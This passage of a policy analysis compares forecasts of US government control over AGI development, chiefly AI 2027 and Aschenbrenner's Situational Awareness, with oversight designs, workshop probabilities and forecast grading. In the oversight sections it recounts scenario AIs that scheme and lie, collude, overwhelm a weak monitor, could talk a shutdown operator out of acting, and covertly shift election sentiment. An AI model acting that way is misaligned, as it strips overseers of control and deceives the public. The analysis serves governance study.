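The study announces four priorities for the project but lists only three: continually assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people, staying able to abandon the race if alignment looks too hard, and planning from the beginning for what happens after AGI. It then lists seven safety features, which the table compares with what Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe.

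| Safety feature | The Project | The Oversight Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports and protected dissent | Not described | Worried researchers brief it after a leak |
| Rules for pausing | A leader decides case by case, as in a war | An emergency shutdown system; otherwise a vote |
| Expert board with powers from Congress | Congress takes part; no board described | Executives and officials, with powers from a contract |
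| Separate teams for audit and for estimating risk | Not described | None; outside researchers help in the slowdown ending |
| Separate office for foreign intelligence and crisis plans | Close work with intelligence agencies; no separate office | Crisis plans made elsewhere in government |
| Technology to verify treaties | A nonproliferation regime, but no verification program | Both countries are working on it by late 2027 |
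| Limits on automated research | Not described | None |

The gaps in the committee's column matter more than those in Aschenbrenner's, because *AI 2027* describes the committee in detail as a guess at what a frightened administration would set up. Aschenbrenner may just not have worked out those details.

The voting rules differ most. In *AI 2027*, researchers who have doubts must persuade a majority to stop the work. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the technical teams must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before they start training a model, use it internally or give it new permissions. The board must then approve by a supermajority. She doesn't specify the fraction, but under a two-thirds rule a board of ten would need seven votes, and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* to keep using Agent-4 would have failed.

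She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, whereas OpenBrain's alignment team can only write memos. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. One designated person would carry out the order and, while on duty, would have no contact with the model, which might otherwise talk them out of it. She admits that low-ranking employees could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but alone they couldn't stop it for more than about an hour.

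Her limit on automated research would affect the race most directly. If AI makes research 30 times faster, people need at least 30 times as many hours to review it properly. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 25 in August 2027 to about 50 in September, while its small number of alignment researchers stays the same. Using AI to help with the review would reduce the workload, but the reviewers would then have to trust that AI.

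Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. The rules are hard to fit into either forecast because fear of China is a main reason for government involvement in both. Officials who feel they are losing a race are unlikely to adopt rules that stop the work whenever the evidence is unclear.

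She therefore wants the people who track foreign progress to be separate from those who build the AI. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their haste. On the Oversight Committee, the researchers and executives who want to continue are the ones arguing that DeepCent is only two months behind. Their estimate is right in the story, but if it had been too alarming, the committee members would have had little reason to question it.

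### One committee, two results

In *AI 2027*, the same committee loses control of the AI in the race ending and keeps it in the slowdown ending. The main difference is where the committee gets its information after the vote. Its formal powers can't explain the different outcomes, because on the day of the vote it has the same members and the same contract in both endings.

In the race ending, almost everything the members learn about Agent-5 comes through Agent-5 itself, its ally Agent-4 or a monitor too weak to understand either. The obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agents 3 and 4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI. Monitoring was limited even before Agent-5. If OpenBrain spent 1% of its compute on monitoring and used a model that cost a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it could check only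 about one in ten of Agent-4's processing steps. The alignment team stays suspicious, but the company ignores its memos along with many other warnings.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes away the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to send one another messages in English. Weaker models are fast enough to read all the messages, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. Earlier detectors raised so many false alarms that AI companies ignored them. The several dozen outside researchers bring expertise and are less inclined to agree with their new colleagues. With their help, the company builds a model that reasons in readable English. Other software rewords this reasoning so that the model can't easily hide a code in it. On large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out.

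The committee members do none of this work themselves. They vote to give the researchers time and permission to do it, and they accept a model that is much slower at research. They are no better at judging an AI than they were in the race ending, but now they can rely on people outside the company and on an AI whose reasoning others can read. The vote alone would probably not have been enough, because if OpenBrain had paused for a month and asked only its own staff and Agent-4 for reassurance, they might well have given it.

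Both endings also depend on someone catching Agent-4. According to a footnote, it is "very plausible" that the AI's scheming would go unnoticed. In that case there would be no memo to leak, and the White House might create a committee later or not at all.

Even in the slowdown ending, where oversight succeeds, it doesn't last. By April 2028 the human researchers can't keep up with Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the safety case and most of the tests that support it. If the researchers made a mistake with an earlier model, they will find out too late. The committee again depends on the AI, as it does in the race ending, but this time the AI happens to be trustworthy. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence that independent experts can help for a few crucial months than that a committee can supervise a superintelligence.

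Officials may also have less influence than their positions suggest. When the companies merge, people who have thought less about superintelligence end up with titles that lose importance within months. The scenario doesn't identify these people, but executives who have spent years building AI would have an advantage over cabinet members when negotiating the merger.

### One project under one President

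All this assumes that the people in charge want to use the AI in the public interest. Aschenbrenner trusts long-tested public institutions to do that more than he trusts chief executives. In Situational Awareness, he also argues against dividing the power among several companies, since Americans don't restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by letting private firms have their own. He adds that private control wouldn't even mean control by chief executives, because the companies' internal checks are so weak that an unvetted employee could misuse a superintelligence without anyone noticing.

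Forethought tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good by concentrating power too much. Competing companies have the expertise to recognize misconduct at a rival and a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, fewer outsiders could tell whether someone had secretly trained the AI to serve a small group. The project also wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else could be left with much weaker ones. The President is also just one person, and could work far more closely with one project than with five.

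Good design could reduce these risks. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these rules would work only as long as the people in charge followed them, whereas a company with competitors must sell good products to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

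The nuclear comparison is inconclusive because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could replace the people who guard it. An officer can refuse an illegal order to launch, but an AI that does the work of officers, analysts and civil servants will refuse illegal orders only if someone has trained it to. Aschenbrenner wants the AIs to follow the Constitution, but whether they do would depend on who can change their training and who can check it. Rival companies would be useful checkers, but they would also be dangerous because each would have a chief executive with a superintelligence. Forethought accepts that power might become highly concentrated even without a merger.

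In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to government ownership on broader grounds. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that officials had discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer rejects both full ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and "soft" nationalization, by which he means shares and profit-sharing rather than Cheng and Katzke's policy levers. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned the companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He also sees a danger to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

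The argument about innovation is strong over a decade but might not persuade a president who thinks the race will end in six months. The concern about speech is more relevant to the forecasts, because people would ask a government-run AI about politics. In *AI 2027*, both parties get equal help from the AI in the 2028 election, but the smaller version of Safer-4 released to the public in May has secret instructions to improve sentiment about AI. The Vice President, who is running on the administration's AI record, trails badly in March but leads by five points by September. The scenario attributes the gain to the peace deal with China, a slower arms buildup and greater openness, but voters cannot know how much the AI contributed.

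The merged project also gives its leaders a reason to act against one another early. A footnote gives examples of how members might justify a secret plan to themselves. An executive might think the President will soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so the executives must act first. The President might think an unelected chief executive controls the AIs, and that the President should start with an executive order and find a longer-term solution later. Each fear makes the other more reasonable. Sharing the logs helps prevent either plan, but the committee made that rule for itself, and the President is a member.

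## How much weight a detailed scenario can bear as a forecast

*AI 2027* includes details nobody could know in advance, such as a committee voting six to four and its members sharing their logs, to make the story concrete enough to argue with. It calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It also describes the forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because the earlier part could mostly extend existing trends in compute and test scores. Nearly every important government decision in the story comes after 2026.

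### How the authors made the political parts

Aschenbrenner argues for his political forecast mainly from the histories of Covid and the atomic bomb, two cases in which the government did act. He doesn't count the important technologies that it left to private firms, so his examples don't show how often it acts.

The *AI 2027* team relied on repeated drafting, about 25 tabletop exercises and outside comments. Repeated drafting is a good way to find events that don't follow from earlier ones. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a happier ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. This is useful evidence of what the team found believable, which may differ from what governments would do.

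A long story also becomes hard to change once it is drafted. According to Lifland, the team could adjust the compute figures late, but moving the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The supplements on AI timelines came late and mainly explain reasoning already in the story. The date when officials join OpenBrain's management, October 2027, therefore depends on a schedule that the team had largely settled before it finished its timeline research.

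CFG took the opposite approach. It listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, much as the oil company Shell does for energy, and built its scenarios from the most important ones. That method covers more possibilities, but readers can't use it to tell which future to expect.

### What a tabletop exercise can show

The exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The group has developed and run more than 30 versions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

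Every game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any person and China has already stolen the weights. Players receive these events as facts, so no game can test whether they will happen. By then, the President in the story has also turned down nationalization and added security terms to OpenBrain's contract. The games are therefore relevant to the Oversight Committee and what follows, but hardly to the earlier government steps. The AI Futures Project chose the date partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates research engineering. The games are built on that assumption, so they cannot confirm it.

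A role-playing exercise is good at exposing plans that fail once someone reacts to them. A player acting as President may decide to seize a company and find that its researchers have quit, or that China has moved first. Every game includes cyberattacks, but the outcomes vary. In some, the government stays "asleep at the wheel" and cedes power to the leading company, and a few escalate to a world war. If thoughtful people can start from the same position and disagree about whether the state takes control at all, the particular committee in *AI 2027* is one possibility among many.

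An exercise can't establish how likely a takeover is. Suppose officials took over the company in 10 of 25 games. Even if the players were a random sample of American officials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60%. But the players aren't a random sample. People who give up an afternoon to simulate AGI probably take it seriously already, while much of the real uncertainty is about whether officials will. Players also have no donors, agency lawyers or reelection campaigns to worry about, and they can complete in minutes a seizure that would spend months in court.

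### One story and several routes

Some arithmetic helps to separate a detailed story from the general outcome it illustrates. Suppose that a story of government control needs five steps. Officials become convinced that superintelligence is close, a shock gives them a reason to act, the President decides to take control, the company gives in, and the courts don't interfere. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

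0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Each step in the scenario is likely, but the scenario as a whole probably won't happen. Suppose there are four such scenarios, say a merger, a joint committee, a compelled contract and a slow accumulation of rules, each with a 17% chance. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.83⁴, or a little over 50%.

The four routes to state control aren't really independent, because all of them need officials to be convinced first. If they share that step and are otherwise separate, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.7 × (1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)⁴), or about 47%. Adding more routes raises the figure, but never above 70%, the chance of the shared step. These numbers are only illustrative, but a person can consistently think the Oversight Committee very unlikely and some kind of state control about as likely as not.

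Aschenbrenner predicts a general outcome, while *AI 2027* describes one particular path to it. If a president seized a company by executive order in early 2028, Aschenbrenner would be broadly right and *AI 2027* would be wrong about the path. If officials took seats in a company's management in late 2027, *AI 2027* would deserve a lot of credit for a hard prediction. Aschenbrenner could claim that outcome too, but he would deserve less credit because his prediction allowed for so many others.

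A broad forecast needs a minimum standard written down beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sets out what evidence would change each of its verdicts on Aschenbrenner's major predictions. It found three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, his expectation that open-source models would fade. If models that anyone can download stay close to the best, guarding a few companies protects less than he assumed, which weakens one of his main reasons for The Project.

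### Eleven people put a number on it

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives a probability for government control, which neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* does. It used a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public sector divisions of two big AI companies.

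The organizers defined AIR-10 as an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing what teams achieved in ten weeks without recent AI with what teams achieved in one week with the new system. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. Participants had to assume that an American developer would build the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

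Each participant made a forecast alone, then saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. After that they looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts. The method doesn't require them to agree, which is sensible for a question this hard.

Participants gave an average 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave 90% intervals for the answer an ideal, fully informed forecaster would give, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. The forecast for a similar question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was lower, at 13%.

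| Form of government-led project | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| A voluntary contract with one company | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| A company's project moved to a government lab partway through | 4% |
| One company compelled by law | 3% |
| Any of these | 34% |

These forms exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added. None exceeds 14%, but they total about one in three. The consortium, which is close to Aschenbrenner's merger, ranked first partly because its definition was broad. Four participants also thought officials wouldn't want to favor one company over the others.

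The 3% for compulsion covers only an order that makes a single company develop the system against its will, which is narrower than the chance that a president uses the Defense Production Act. If a company willingly signed a contract and the President then used the act to put that contract ahead of the company's other work, the organizers would count it as a voluntary contract. They would count a forced merger of several companies as a consortium.

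If there were a government-led project, participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying this by their average probability of a government-led project gives roughly a 16% chance of both. Military control is plausible because national security is the most likely reason for starting such a project and the Pentagon has the money. However, the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and a military project might have to exclude the foreign researchers on whom the AI companies depend.

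### What history adds

The organizers also did the counting that Aschenbrenner didn't do. They classified 35 past American innovations by whether the government had led the work.

| Class of innovation | Share that the government led |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies, with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
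| Megaprojects that cost over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

AIR-10 fits all five classes, so a person could use the table to defend almost any forecast. With every class weighted equally, the organizers' statistical tool gave 59% (range 21 to 88%). None of the 35 cases involved nationalizing a company partway through the work.

The megaproject figure probably deserves less weight than it got in the workshop, where participants who explained their revisions cited it most often. Very expensive projects have tended to need government funding because nobody else could pay for them, but private investors are already paying for AI on that scale.

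Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and their first estimates closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9). Their forecasts stayed well below 59% mainly because they expected officials to prefer a supporting role and thought AI might advance too quickly for a slow government to organize a project. The wide interval is as important a result as the 34%, because eleven people are too few to settle the question and a record of accurate one-year forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy over ten years.

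### Where the scenarios fall in the workshop's question

The events in *AI 2027* would count as a "no" in the 34% forecast, so that figure is not the chance that something like the scenario comes true. OpenBrain's research reaches ten times its normal speed in June 2027, but officials don't join its management until October. When the first AIR-10 appears, the government has a contract and some security staff, but no say over when training starts or stops. Even the later committee might not count as a "yes", because the story doesn't give the government its own copy of the model to use as it likes.

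Aschenbrenner's forecast would count as a "yes" if The Project began on his schedule, before the intelligence explosion. If The Project began rather late, as he told Patel was more likely, the forecast could also count as a "no". Three participants made the related point that the government would more likely acquire such a system once it existed and officials had realized what it could do.

The 34% thus leaves out takeovers a few months after AIR-10, when a frightened government might be most likely to act. The state must be at least as likely to gain control before superintelligence as it is by AIR-10, and is probably much more likely. By the participants' reasoning, though, the case for expecting a project to be ready in time gets weaker the sooner AIR-10 arrives.

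### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, using events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 75%. The best AI scored 74.5% on a test of software engineering in mid-2025, compared with a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

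None of this grading covers a government decision. The text for 2025 mentions the government once, when OpenBrain assures it that a new model will refuse malicious requests. Lifland and Kokotajlo comment there on how well real models could hack or help with bioweapons, but they don't assess the assurance. The US government first acts in the story with the defense contract of late 2026, so good marks for 2025 are evidence that the team understands AI but don't test its understanding of Washington.

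Two other results bear on the politics. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its authors found that the real lead was zero to two months. One of them also agreed, in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them. If several companies are roughly equally advanced, a committee inside one of them doesn't control frontier AI, and officials have more reason to prefer a consortium or rules for everyone.

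The scenario, published in April 2025, places the Oversight Committee 30 months later. At 65% of that pace, the committee would arrive in about February 2029, just after Trump's successor took office. At 75%, the figure from averaging the predictions one by one, it would arrive around August 2028, during an election campaign. Either delay would change the political pressures involved. The calculation also assumes that political events slow at the same rate as AI progress, but the Pentagon's contracts, which came more than a year earlier than in the scenario, suggest that they don't.

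### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' own expectations have moved by years since they began writing, first later and then earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | What the authors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median was 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Medians of late 2030 and early 2035 |
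| April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the update's authors thought 2027 likely |

The rows track different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but the direction is clear. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but were somewhat more confident in them because they had better evidence.

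The large revision came less than three months later. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They were right to change their minds, but when something this unlikely under a model happens within three months, the model is probably overconfident.

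These revisions affect the political story because its officials react to how fast AI advances. In *AI 2027*, AI takes about a year to go from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. *AI 2027* also described a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so the same progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A White House would struggle to set up any committee in ten weeks, while five years is long enough for Congress to pass several laws and for voters to replace the President.

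### When officials read the forecast

A scenario forecast can influence the officials whose decisions it predicts, because they can read it. In May 2025, Vice President Vance talked about reading *AI 2027*, according to the weekly news roundup *AI 117 OpenAI buys device maker io*. When his interviewer asked whether the government might have to pause AI, Vance said he didn't know and wondered whether China would pause too.

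Officials who read a scenario may act on it, which could make it more or less accurate. If the race convinces them, they may try harder to win it, as the officials in the story do. But an official who finds the ending convincing may demand outside experts and access to the models in early 2027, months before anyone in the story does, and so make the scenario wrong. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that overconfident claims that a US government project is coming could lead other countries to start their own, which would then give the US government a reason to start one.

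Part of the influence of *AI 2027* comes from its format. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real to people than an abstract argument does. That helps it get an official's attention but makes it poor at conveying uncertainty. A review in Inference Magazine recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction. An official who has read only one detailed story about AGI may well have read this one. Several competing scenarios would help by showing readers how the same starting point could lead to different governments. The *AI 2027* team offered $2,500 for good alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few exciting ones appeared.

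The forecasters now also try to influence the policy they forecast. In August 2026 they published proposals for regulating American AI companies, and on September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project blog. Their November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so the forecast can't be tested if the update persuades officials to do so.
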